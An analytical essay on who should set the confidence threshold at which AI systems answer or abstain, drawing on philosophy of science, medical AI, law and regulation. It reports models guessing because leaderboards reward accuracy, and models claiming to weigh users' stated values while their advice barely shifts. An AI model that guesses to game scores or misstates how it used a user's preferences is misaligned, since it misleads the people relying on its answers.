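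Even a developer that knew how much a wrong answer would harm each user might not set the threshold accordingly. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong answer does 9 units of harm, so the user's best threshold is 0.9. If the developer gains the full 1 from a right answer but bears only a tenth of the harm from a wrong one, through complaints and lost trust, its own best threshold is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. If it also loses 0.3 whenever the system declines to answer, because disappointed users try a rival, its threshold falls to about 0.32. These numbers are invented, and liability for wrong answers could change them, but the developer's threshold will be too low whenever its share of the benefit from answering is larger than its share of the harm.

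Central control also means one mistake can affect everyone. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on its answers in ChatGPT because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, which was meant for harder problems, and didn't restore it until 4 February. A developer could lower an answering threshold by accident in the same way, and users would probably find that harder to notice than a faster reply.

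Routine updates can change the threshold as well. When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. A user who had learned how far to trust the old model's "I'm not sure" would have had to relearn this for its replacement.

OpenAI accepts that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how OpenAI's models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some of it where they didn't. Surveys like this can reveal a default that most people dislike, but averaging 1,000 opinions still produces a single default, and it can't show how serious an error would be for a particular user.

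### Why accuracy leaderboards reward guessing

Developers also compete on public tests, most of which give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that when graders on such tests mark each response only right or wrong, guessing is the best strategy, however low the model's confidence.

This can discourage developers from making changes that would help users. In a test where the prompt stated no scoring rule, GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if its answers conflicted. This check lowered its right answers from 49% to 42% of the questions and its wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. It prevented about 30 errors for every 7 right answers it lost, so it was worthwhile for anyone with an error penalty above about 0.23, but a developer that adopted it would fall seven points on an accuracy leaderboard. The check also lowered accuracy for the other three models.

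The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the main tests that developers already compete on. When a test rewards only accuracy, its prompt would tell the model to make its best guess. A model that is cautious in ordinary use could then guess during the test without losing points. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models to show the effect. With no rule in the prompt, the cautious GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA questions right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When the prompt told them never to abstain, GPT-5-mini led 21.8% to 20.2%.

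OpenAI argues that adding a few separate hallucination tests wouldn't be enough, because hundreds of accuracy tests would still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis agrees that not penalising errors encourages developers to have their models attempt everything, but it makes an exception for tasks such as coding, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. That exception fits the earlier calculations, since a programmer can often catch an error by running the code.

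#### Limits of the remedy

A model could follow the stated rule in every test and still guess freely in conversation, where people rarely state one. Kalai and colleagues recognise that tests without a stated rule are more like ordinary use. Their remedy removes a penalty for choosing a cautious default, but developers still choose the default.

*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) objects that error penalties depend only on the final response, not on how a model spreads its probability over the alternatives. Suppose two models each give a wrong answer a probability of 0.5. One puts most of the remainder on "I don't know", while the other puts it on a different wrong answer. An ordinary penalty scores them equally, but the paper's metric scores the first higher. This could help a developer choose which version to improve. The difference matters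 less to users, who would get the same wrong answer from both.

Developers also have more freedom than the argument may suggest, because they decide which results to advertise. SimpleQA records abstentions separately from errors, yet Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy is often its headline figure, which its creators did not intend. They cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Three of the four people who wrote the paper work or have worked for OpenAI. This is a reason to be careful about an explanation that places much of the blame on tests, though it doesn't weaken the mathematics.

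Recent rankings suggest that leaderboards do put pressure on developers to let their models guess, but that developers can resist it. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, just above Claude Opus 5.5 at 59, even though Gemini guessed on 11% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly and Claude guessed on 50%. Guessing less evidently didn't keep Gemini from ranking near the top, so leaderboards only partly excuse a developer whose model still guesses heavily.

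### Whether users leave a system that abstains

Another possible defence is that users would abandon a chatbot that often said "I don't know". This is plausible, particularly when a free rival always has an answer, but it remains a conjecture without data on how many people leave and why.

OpenAI's release notes provide some indirect evidence. In March 2026, the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the changes reflected user feedback. So some users did find the caution frustrating, but the notes include no figures for users leaving. The update wasn't simply a move towards more guessing, since it also targeted phrasing that was too declarative and, according to OpenAI, made answers more accurate.

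Users who complain that a system won't answer may want it to search, ask a question or suggest someone who could help, rather than give more wrong answers. A user might leave after a bare "I don't know" but stay if the system also offers a useful next step.

A developer could test different thresholds by randomly assigning users to them. OpenAI already uses continuing experiments to adjust thinking time, balancing answer quality against speed. If a threshold experiment counted only return visits, it could favour a threshold that misleads users, because someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to leave. The developer would also need to check a sample of the answers and ask users what they did with them.

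### What deployers know and which cut-offs they can change

Deployers often know much more than developers about the consequences of answering wrongly or not answering. A pharmacy chain knows that its chatbot is answering customers, that a pharmacist is on duty until eight, and roughly how long the queue is. For questions about combining medicines, it could use a threshold of 0.95 during the day and send customers to an emergency line at night. The model's developer would have to guess all of these circumstances.

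OpenAI's rules let deployers (which OpenAI calls "developers") override the default against giving definitive medical advice. A hospital could therefore allow firmer answers on a service for its doctors than a pharmacy would allow for its customers.

Commercial tools also let deployers apply a cut-off without retraining anything, though deployers have to know what the score means. Amazon Textract gives a score for each field it reads from a form, and Amazon Comprehend gives one for each name or sentiment it detects. Amazon tells customers to filter on these scores, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a personal blog about Amazon's AI tools. But the blog warns that when a chatbot invents a shop's returns policy and adds "Confidence: 97%", the figure is just more generated text.

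That warning is sound for raw figures, but a model's stated confidence can still be useful. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, applying a cut-off to GPT-5-nano's stated confidence removed nearly all of its losses at high penalties. A deployer can use such figures after checking them against known answers.

For answers based on documents, the blog recommends the "contextual grounding" check in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which scores how well the supplied passages support an answer. The check would catch the invented returns policy but not an answer copied accurately from last year's policy, so a grounding score of 0.9 doesn't mean the answer has a 90% chance of being right.

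A deployer who never changes a tool's default threshold has let the vendor choose it. A threshold that suits a shop's returns desk may be far too low for its pharmacy. Vendors should therefore explain in the manual what the confidence score measures, which questions they tested it on, and how they weighed wrong answers against unanswered questions when setting the default.

Manuals can also encourage deployers to treat all doubt as a defect. Splunk's *Reducing hesitation and uncertainty*, part of the software company's guide to monitoring AI systems, groups hesitation with incomplete answers and repeated disclaimers. Its example is a model that says it is hard to know whether humans cause climate change. That hesitation is a fault, since the evidence is strong. Splunk blames missing context, an ambiguous prompt and too much randomness in how the model picks its words. Better context can justify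 more confidence, but if the evidence itself is thin, a deployer who reduces the hesitation hides a warning that users need.

Deployers have their own reasons to set the threshold too low, because abstaining often means paying someone to answer. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot for which a correct answer is worth 1, an error is a loss of 9 to the customer, and each referral takes staff time worth 3. If the chain counts the customer's loss and the staff time in full, its threshold is (9 − 3)/10, or 0.6. This may be reasonable, since a pharmacist answering easy questions has less time for hard ones. But if the chain counts only a third of the customer's loss, the threshold becomes (3 − 3)/4, or 0, and the chatbot should answer everything. A deployer's knowledge of where the system is used helps customers only if the deployer also takes their losses seriously.

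## The case for and against users setting the threshold

The user acts on an AI system's answer and is usually harmed if it is wrong. Developers and deployers often don't know how serious that harm would be, or have reasons to discount some of it, so it seems natural to let users set the threshold. In the 1950s, philosophers of science debated much the same idea about scientists and the people who rely on them.

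### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic version of the argument from inductive risk, described earlier. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough to accept it, based on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner would want to be more confident that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so the scientist makes a value judgement, perhaps without noticing. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

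The argument also applies to AI. If withholding an answer does neither good nor harm, a developer who makes a model withhold answers about drugs whenever its confidence is below 0.9 has decided, for everyone who asks, that a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. In his example, a test shows that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of active virus. A doctor wants the vaccine for a child, and a vet wants it for a pet monkey. Suppose the probability is 0.99, the vet needs 0.9 and the doctor needs 0.999. If the scientist announces that the vaccine is safe, the doctor may rely on it when they shouldn't. If the scientist rejects that claim, the vet loses a vaccine worth using. Always applying the strictest standard would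 be wrong for everyone who needs less certainty, and Stephen John's fixed standard for public statements comes close to doing this.

Jeffrey proposes giving the doctor and the vet the probability and letting each decide. He also mentions an alternative, in which the scientist decides separately for each use. An AI system could likewise show its confidence and let the user set the threshold, or it could find out what the user's losses are and apply a threshold to match.

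#### Whether a probability avoids the problem

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.99 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99, and must have judged the evidence for that to be good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he called the objection one of the weightiest against his view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He insisted only that they couldn't rescue the idea that scientists accept hypotheses.

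Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* strengthens Rudner's rejoinder by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions, and concludes that science advisers have to make value judgements. On the other side, Betz argues that scientists can avoid judging how much certainty is enough if they thoroughly qualify their claims, as reported in Kaivanto and Steel's *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (2019).

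Rudner's rejoinder is right about AI, but it matters less than it may seem. Suppose a developer tests 200 answers that the system would label 92% certain, and 184 of them are right. The true rate could plausibly be from about 88% to 96%, so a user with a threshold of 90% can't be sure the answer clears it. Someone had to decide that 200 tests were enough, which measure of confidence to use, and whether the test questions resembled the user's. The developer could follow Betz and show the range, but would have to choose how wide to make it.

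However, these choices usually do less harm than a badly chosen threshold. If the true rate is 0.88, a user with an error penalty of 9 loses an average of 0.2 by accepting the answer. If the developer had fixed the threshold at 0.5, the same user might receive answers with a confidence of 0.55 and would lose an average of 3.5 on each one they accepted. Showing users a probability lets them make most, but not all, of the value judgement.

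### A threshold for each patient

The ethicist Kathleen Creel and three co-authors made a similar case about medicine in a *Nature Medicine* commentary (summarised in Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes*, 2022). They argue that diagnostic software shouldn't build in one threshold for all patients, because patients differ in how they weigh a missed disease against an unnecessary procedure.

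Their main example is breast screening. An AI system estimates the probability that a mammogram shows cancer, and someone must decide whether to recall the patient, usually for a biopsy. A lower threshold sends more healthy women for biopsies, while a higher one misses more cancers. Like Kaplan's choice between convicting and acquitting, this is a choice between two actions, with no option to withhold an answer. But it raises the same question of whose losses should determine the threshold.

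The commentary compares six ways of making the decision:

| Pathway | What the AI produces | Does it involve the patient's values? | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A probability of cancer | Yes | Makes a recommendation to suit the patient |
| B | A recommendation to suit the patient | Yes | Accepts or overturns it |
| C | A probability of cancer | No | Makes a recommendation |
| D | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | No | Accepts or overturns it |
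| E | A decision from a fixed threshold | No | Nothing |
| F | A decision to suit the patient | Yes | Nothing |

Creel and her co-authors recommend more research on pathways A and B, although Stanford HAI describes them as favouring only the approach in which the doctor sees the probability. Pathway A is close to Jeffrey's proposal, except that a clinician helps the patient use the probability. Pathway B resembles his alternative of making a separate decision for each use.

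The team suggests finding out what patients want with a questionnaire like those financial advisers give investors. Patients would answer questions about false alarms, missed cancers, overtreatment, and how much they value extra years of life in good or poor health. One question might be whether they would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer.

The team also surveyed patient-advocacy groups in the United States. Most respondents were comfortable with AI only if it worked alongside a human reader. Most also worried that a reader or an algorithm would hide uncertainty about their scan, or manage it without considering their values. This is good evidence against hidden thresholds, at least for patients engaged enough to join such groups. It is weaker evidence that patients want to set the threshold themselves, since someone can want a doctor to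 consider their fears and still want the doctor to make the decision.

#### How the number can go wrong

Stanford HAI suggests that a patient averse to treatment might have a threshold of 90% or higher. In Kaplan's formula, a threshold of 90% means that an unnecessary follow-up is nine times as bad as a missed cancer, which hardly anyone believes. The figure is only an illustration, but people choose numbers like it when they think "only if you're sure". By the same formula, a woman who considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy needs a threshold of 5%.

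Clinicians disagree about thresholds too. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant. A commonly recommended threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine operations on benign tumours for each operation on a malignant one. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5%, which accepts up to 19 benign operations per malignant one, to 40%, which accepts up to 1.5. A developer who consulted doctors in only one country could set a threshold that doctors elsewhere would reject, and patients might disagree with the doctors in every country.

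Creel and her co-authors concede several difficulties. The questionnaire's wording could influence the answers, and many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis. Someone who normally avoids treatment may want to be cautious this time, so the system has to let them override their profile. Clinicians may be unwilling or unprepared to use the profile. If the training data were sparse or unrepresentative, a single probability would look more precise than it was, and a range might be better. Some patients will have no preference or won't state one, so the software still needs a sensible default. Someone other than the patient has to choose that default, which brings back part of Rudner's problem.

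### Which probability to show

Even a user with a clear threshold needs to see the right probability. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, imagine a patient with chest discomfort for whom an AI tool gives five possible causes:

| Cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 52% | 0.1% |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% |
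| Pulmonary embolism | 8% | 10% |
| Aortic dissection | 4% | 50% |

If the tool reports only "reflux", the patient's risk appears to be 0.1%. Multiplying each cause's probability by its risk and adding the results gives 5.6%, more than fifty times as much. Aortic dissection is the least likely cause but contributes 2 of those 5.6 percentage points. The numbers are hypothetical, but the arithmetic applies to any case where a less likely cause is much more dangerous.

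Adding "52% confident" to the label wouldn't fix this, because a patient deciding whether to go to hospital needs the probability of serious harm, not the probability that the top diagnosis is right. Suppose two patients each have a 70% chance of a usually harmless condition with a 1% risk of serious harm. The remaining 30% is the chance of a condition with a 2% risk for one patient and a 90% risk for the other. Their overall risks are 1.3% and 27.7%, but the system would show both the same label and confidence. By contrast, Jeffrey's doctor and vet needed only one probability because they were asking about one hypothesis.

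Humpherys and Jones also work out when the label alone is enough. Their test multiplies the total probability of the other answers by the largest difference in risk between any of them and the top answer. If the result is smaller than the gap between the top answer's risk and the threshold, the extra detail can't change the decision. In their breast-imaging example, a "probably benign" category has a 1% risk of cancer and the next category has a 6% risk. With 90% confidence in the first category, the other could add at most 0.1 × 5, or 0.5 percentage points, so a patient with a threshold of 2% can rely on the label. With 70% confidence, the other category adds 1.5 points, and the actual risk of 2.5% is above the patient's threshold.

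The figures can still be wrong in ways no patient could detect. Suppose the developer built the tool at a site where 90% of cases are "probably benign", and a clinic uses it where only 60% are. The standard correction lowers a reported 70% to 28%, and the cancer risk rises from 2.5% to 4.6%. Choosing their own threshold doesn't help patients whose clinic never made that correction.

### Whether models act on stated values

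A user who describes their values in words influences the threshold only if the system acts on the description. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 act on such descriptions. Each model advised on one cancer patient and one heart patient, first with no stated preferences and then with each of 12 statements, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

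All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, out of a maximum of 4. When a statement implied that the rating should rise or fall, Gemini's rating moved that way in 62.5% of cases and DeepSeek's in all of them. Basu then tried six changes to the prompt with GPT-5.2, and none produced a statistically significant improvement. When the model had to list the patient's values before reasoning, its rating moved slightly less.

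A small shift in advice isn't necessarily a mistake, because the same treatment may be best for patients with quite different values. The experiment had no independent measure of how far the advice should have moved. It also used only two patients, one run per condition and the models' own ratings. Still, it shows that a model's claim to have taken a user's preferences into account is no evidence that its advice changed. This is consistent with the earlier experiments in which models mostly ignored the stated penalty for an error. Users who want a different threshold therefore need a control that software enforces, or a model whose supplier has tested its response to such requests.

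#### Labelling the values built in

A model also has leanings when the user states no preference. In Basu's experiment, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness without stated preferences, while Claude and Gemini averaged 2.0. A patient who asked only one of them could not know that another might lean the other way.

The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announces a paper in *NEJM AI*, led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, that proposes labels to disclose such leanings. The "Values In the Model" label would resemble a nutrition label and show, for example, whether a tool tends towards aggressive treatment or puts a patient's autonomy above preventing harm. To fill it in, testers would give the tool clinical cases in which values conflict and compare its choices with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others. In one case, a young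 woman with anorexia and heart complications refuses food supplements. Clinicians split 47% to 53% over whether to respect her refusal or prevent imminent harm, and 14 language models also disagreed.

Kohane is also comparing models' decisions with those of different communities, including people in rural India and in Chinese and American cities, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025). The comparison could show whether one label would work in every country. Basu argues that a single label per model would already be too coarse, since GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 on the heart case and 3.0 on the cancer case. Each specialty had only one patient, so the difference may come from the patients rather than the specialties.

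Rudner thought scientists should be precise about the value judgements they make, and labels would go some way towards that. A label for an answering threshold could be fairly simple, giving the default for each subject, the error penalty it implies, and the coverage and accuracy at that setting. It wouldn't show why the developer chose the number, because people sometimes choose thresholds out of convenience or inertia, as Kaivanto and Steel point out. It also wouldn't let users change the threshold, though it might help them choose another system.

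### When users choose badly

Doctors and economists have spent decades trying to measure what patients value. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living with an illness for certain and a treatment that restores normal health with probability p and otherwise kills them. The interviewer varies p, as in the similar method described earlier. In another method, people say how many years of life in poor health they would trade for fewer years in good health.

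Yu and colleagues warn that the answers are sensitive to framing and context. An answering threshold could easily have the same problem, since "right nine times in ten" sounds better than "wrong one time in ten". Whoever writes the question would then have some control over the threshold, even though the user appears to have chosen it. Surveys of whole populations are cheaper than interviews, but a group's average may not match any particular patient's values.

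Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely specify a threshold, so the default often matters more than whether users can change it. If half the users have an error penalty of 1 and half have a penalty of 9, raising the default from 0 to 0.75 increases the average score on the 1,000 questions in the earlier table from −152 to 358. If one user in 20 then picks their own ideal threshold, the average rises by only about 5 more points.

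Users who do choose a threshold may end up worse off. Someone with a penalty of 9 scores 130 points at the default of 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.9 gains them 150 points, but lowering it to 0.5 loses them 500. On average, changing the threshold is therefore worthwhile only if they have at least a 77% chance of moving it the right way. For someone with a penalty of 1, the figure is 78%. Many users surely know whether an error would be serious for them, but fewer know what 0.75 means in practice. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues described earlier, labels and percentages barely changed how accurate people thought an answer was.

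Users may also lower the threshold to get the answer they want. Suppose the patient with chest discomfort hopes it is only reflux. The system gives no answer at a threshold of 0.9, so the patient keeps lowering it until the answer "reflux" appears at 0.52. Anyone who lowers the threshold until an answer appears is in effect using a threshold of 0. As with the two medicines earlier, the reassuring answer should have the stricter threshold, but a wishful user gives it the looser one.

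The user's choice therefore deserves more weight when they make it before seeing the answer, understand what the setting does, and will bear the consequences. None of this makes the developer a better judge of what the user values.

### When someone else pays for the error

In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after using facial recognition to investigate a public lewdness case. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he said the man they were looking for was 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The police were the users, but the error harmed Williams. If officers lose little from a wrong match and gain a lot from a quick arrest, they may prefer a threshold that is far too low for the people they arrest.

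A higher threshold might not have prevented this arrest, and it would not replace checking a suspect's height. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes wrongful arrests in Florida to officers who treated possible matches as probable cause rather than as leads to investigate. Still, the argument for letting users set the threshold depends on users risking their own interests, and police searching for a suspect risk someone else's.

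Medical choices can also affect other people. A woman who wants a biopsy at a 1% chance of cancer may take an appointment from someone with a 20% chance. Yu and colleagues discuss a 14-year-old boy of below-average height who might receive growth hormone. He may think a possible gain of 2 centimetres is worth the effort, while his doctor worries about two years of daily injections and his insurer objects to paying. Each of them could instruct GPT-4 to reflect their own viewpoint, so a rule that "the user decides" would give the choice to whichever of them was using it.

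#### What parties may agree about proof

A similar question arises in civil law, where people can change some rules of proof by contract. These agreements usually concern the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence falls short, rather than the standard of proof. Article 1356 of the French Civil Code allows contracts about proof only for rights the parties are free to give up, and such a contract can't create an irrebuttable presumption in favour of one side. Article 2698 of the Italian Civil Code voids an agreement to shift the burden if it makes exercising a right excessively difficult for one party. The European Union's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms includes, in its list of terms that may be unfair, those that place on a consumer a burden of proof that should lie with the business.

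These rules suggest sensible limits for AI. Users could lower the threshold when they would bear the losses themselves, but not when the losses would fall on someone else, such as a suspect, a tenant or another person's child. A developer couldn't treat a sentence in its terms of service as proof that users had chosen a threshold of 0.3.

### Controls that could work

A slider from 0 to 1 gives the most precise control, but users have to turn their concerns into a number. It would be easier to use if it showed the results of each setting. For the 1,000 questions in the table, it could show that at a threshold of 0.5 the system answers 90 of every 100 questions and gets about 13 wrong, while at 0.9 it answers 40 and gets about one wrong.

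Professionals can use more detail. *Use of What-if Scenarios to Help Explain Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) describes a neonatal care system that catches only 51.6% of abnormal cases at its default threshold of 0.5. The paper plots how many abnormal cases the system catches against how many false alarms it raises, so physicians can choose a different threshold.

Any slider should apply to recalibrated confidence, not a raw score. Kaivanto and Steel explain that the best cut-off for a raw score depends on how common a condition is, as well as on how bad each kind of error is. In their example, healthy people score 0 on average and people with the disease score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed diagnosis, the best cut-off is 1 when half the people tested have the disease, but about 2.1 when one in ten has it. Patients may know how much they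 fear a missed diagnosis, but they can't be expected to know how common the disease is at their clinic, which a calibrated probability already takes into account.

Most people would probably find it easier to choose between plain-language options than to set a number. The options could be "give me your best guess", "answer if you're probably right" and "answer only if you're nearly certain". The deployer can assign each option a tested threshold and publish it. Three options are less precise than a number, but as with fixed tiers, a roughly right threshold works almost as well as the exact one.

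Displaying the probability with every answer is the option closest to Jeffrey's proposal, and it doesn't make users choose a setting in advance. But the evidence that people use these probabilities well is mixed. Humpherys and Jones note that the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues didn't compare categories with probabilities. The experiment therefore can't show whether a percentage would have made the radiologists more careful.

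A system could also ask users to decide only when they would reasonably differ. Suppose it has answers to 1,000 questions, 400 with a confidence of 0.97, 100 with 0.35, and 500 between 0.5 and 0.9. If users' thresholds range from 0.5 to 0.9, everyone would want the first 400 answers and nobody would want the 100 at 0.35, so the choice matters only for the other 500. For these, the system could tell the user how confident it is, such as about 85%, and ask whether they want to see the answer. Users would then decide before knowing whether the answer was the one they hoped for.

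Some users would say yes every time out of curiosity. A developer could check for this by comparing how often users accept at different confidence levels. If they accept as readily at 55% as at 85%, they aren't choosing a threshold, and the system should go back to the default.

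## The case for and against regulators setting the threshold

Developers, deployers and users can each choose a threshold without counting the losses it causes others. A legislature or regulator could count everyone's losses, and courts already apply standards of proof that neither side in a case has chosen. But a public rule has to cover many situations, and its writers may know less about them than the companies do.

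### Standards fixed before the case begins

The US Supreme Court's *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) concerned a New York law that let the state permanently end parents' rights over a neglected child if it proved the neglect by a preponderance of the evidence. Officials had taken three children from John and Annie Santosky, the youngest when he was three days old. The court ruled, five to four, that the state needed at least clear and convincing evidence.

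The court also said that the standard of proof must be set in advance and suit cases in general. New York's lawyers wanted the judges to assess the state's procedures as a package, including the parents' right to a lawyer and to several hearings. The court replied that it had never approved choosing a standard case by case, and that both sides and the judge must know at the outset how the standard divides the risk of error. The ruling set only a minimum, so states could require more. New Hampshire and Louisiana already required proof beyond reasonable doubt.

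Tribe had reached a similar view eleven years earlier. Another reason he wanted lawmakers rather than jurors to set the standard was equal treatment. A juror who weighs the consequences for one defendant may accept weaker proof against someone with a bad reputation. DeKay rejected Tribe's algebra but agreed with him on this point, citing *Santosky* in support.

### What carries over to AI

If regulators published a threshold, people would know in advance how confident a system must at least be to answer. A pharmacy chain could then estimate how many drug questions its staff would have to answer, and customers would have some idea of what "I don't know" meant. A public threshold would also make treatment more equal, since two customers with the same question would get the same minimum protection whichever chain they used and whether or not they paid for a premium service.

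The strongest reason for a public rule is to protect people who never asked the system anything. Someone whom an AI system wrongly links to benefit fraud didn't choose the product or agree to its terms, and can't switch to a more careful supplier. The same is true of suspects in police face matching.

A minimum that others may raise but not lower suited the Santoskys' case, because the court judged that wrongly ending a family was far worse than leaving a child in an uneasy position for longer. It suits AI less well when not answering is the dangerous outcome. A minimum of 0.9 for all medical questions would have prevented the assistant from answering on the mountainside. Minimum thresholds make most sense when someone will use the answer against another person, and least when the user urgently needs help and has nobody else to ask.

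The court's refusal to consider the safeguards as a package doesn't carry over well to AI either. It reasoned that lawyers and hearings give a judge information, but only the standard of proof determines how sure the judge must be. With AI, other safeguards can change the right threshold. It is lower when a reviewer catches errors, just as it is when the reader is a specialist. A regulator who ignored the reviewer would set the threshold too high and block useful answers, but one who took the company's word that the reviewer catches errors would make a worse mistake.

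*Santosky* also discusses repeated attempts. A state that failed to prove neglect could gather more evidence and try again, as New York had done after losing its first case against the Santoskys. An official can likewise ask an AI system the same question many times. If each search independently has a 5% chance of wrongly naming somebody, ten searches have about a 40% chance of producing at least one wrong name. A rule for such uses should therefore limit or record repeat searches as well as set a threshold.

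### Making companies disclose accuracy

The lightest kind of public rule makes companies publish figures but lets them set the threshold. The European Union's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but doesn't specify a number (European Commission, *Article 15*). Article 13 requires the instructions for deployers to include the level of accuracy, the metrics behind it and any known circumstances that could affect it (European Commission, *Article 13*).

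"Appropriate" is vague, but Tribe thought that in some areas open-ended principles had advantages over precise rules when a standard has to guide other people for years. The Act also covers systems as different as exam-marking software and medical devices. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), an analysis from the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls this broad scope a central challenge for putting the Act into practice.

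A declared accuracy figure can mislead a deployer even when it is true. The system in the earlier table of 1,000 questions is 81% accurate if it answers everything and 97% accurate with a threshold of 0.9. A supplier could honestly declare either figure, but the deployer couldn't learn from either one that the system leaves 600 questions unanswered at 0.9. Article 13 requires suppliers to name their metrics but doesn't specify coverage as one of them. To help anyone choose a threshold, a disclosure rule would have to require both accuracy and coverage at several thresholds.

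These duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment (The National Law Review), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Most everyday chatbot conversations will still fall outside these two articles, because the articles cover only high-risk systems.

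### Approving a product at one operating point

A regulator can instead check a particular cut-off before a product goes on sale. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. Software like this can find more disease if its maker accepts more false alarms. The maker has to pick one combination of detection rate and false-alarm rate, known as the operating point, and show that the product achieves it.

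The trial enrolled 900 patients. Its designers decided beforehand that the software had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected about 87% and cleared about 90%. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software misses 26 of them and sends 80 healthy people to a specialist. The FDA could judge whether that was acceptable for patients who often go without an eye examination, and it didn't need to know exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Tribe's method for lawmakers, described earlier, also compares achievable sets of results.

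The software also gives no result if the photographs are too poor, a form of abstaining that depends on image quality rather than confidence in a diagnosis.

Approval gives patients more protection than disclosure, because a product with an unacceptable operating point never reaches them. Approval works for a retina test because the test looks for one disease and specialists can establish who has it. The maker of a chatbot that discusses thousands of illnesses would need evidence for each kind of question, and a trial of one version might provide little information about the next.

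### Setting numerical limits on behaviour

China's national standard for generative AI services, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets numerical limits on how often a chatbot refuses to answer (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). Its recommended test uses one bank of questions that a model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first and at most 5% of the second.

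These limits concern content, but they could also affect the confidence threshold for answering. The questions to refuse cover 17 kinds of risk, including subversion, separatism, pornography and discrimination. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered", with no exception for a model that is unsure. If testers count "I don't know" as a refusal, a model may abstain on no more than 5% of the ordinary questions, however low its confidence.

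The standard is much less exact about accuracy. It requires technical measures to reduce errors but sets no maximum error rate. For sensitive services such as medical information, grossly inaccurate content counts as one of 31 safety risks, and at least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of all of them. But the test bank needs only 20 questions on that risk out of at least 2,000, so a model could fail all 20 and lose one percentage point.

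The standard is a recommendation. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, explains that the 2024 draft was not legally binding but might become binding in practice, because companies use it when they apply for a licence. Developers run the tests themselves, and then the authorities run their own. Provincial regulators often expect more than the draft required, and the technology company NetEase advised developers to show that their models refuse at least 97% of the questions they should refuse.

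Small tests make such limits less precise than they appear. The standard calls for at least 300 questions from each bank, and a model tested on 300 ordinary questions may refuse up to 15, or 5%. A model with a long-run refusal rate of 6% on such questions would still pass a little over a quarter of the time.

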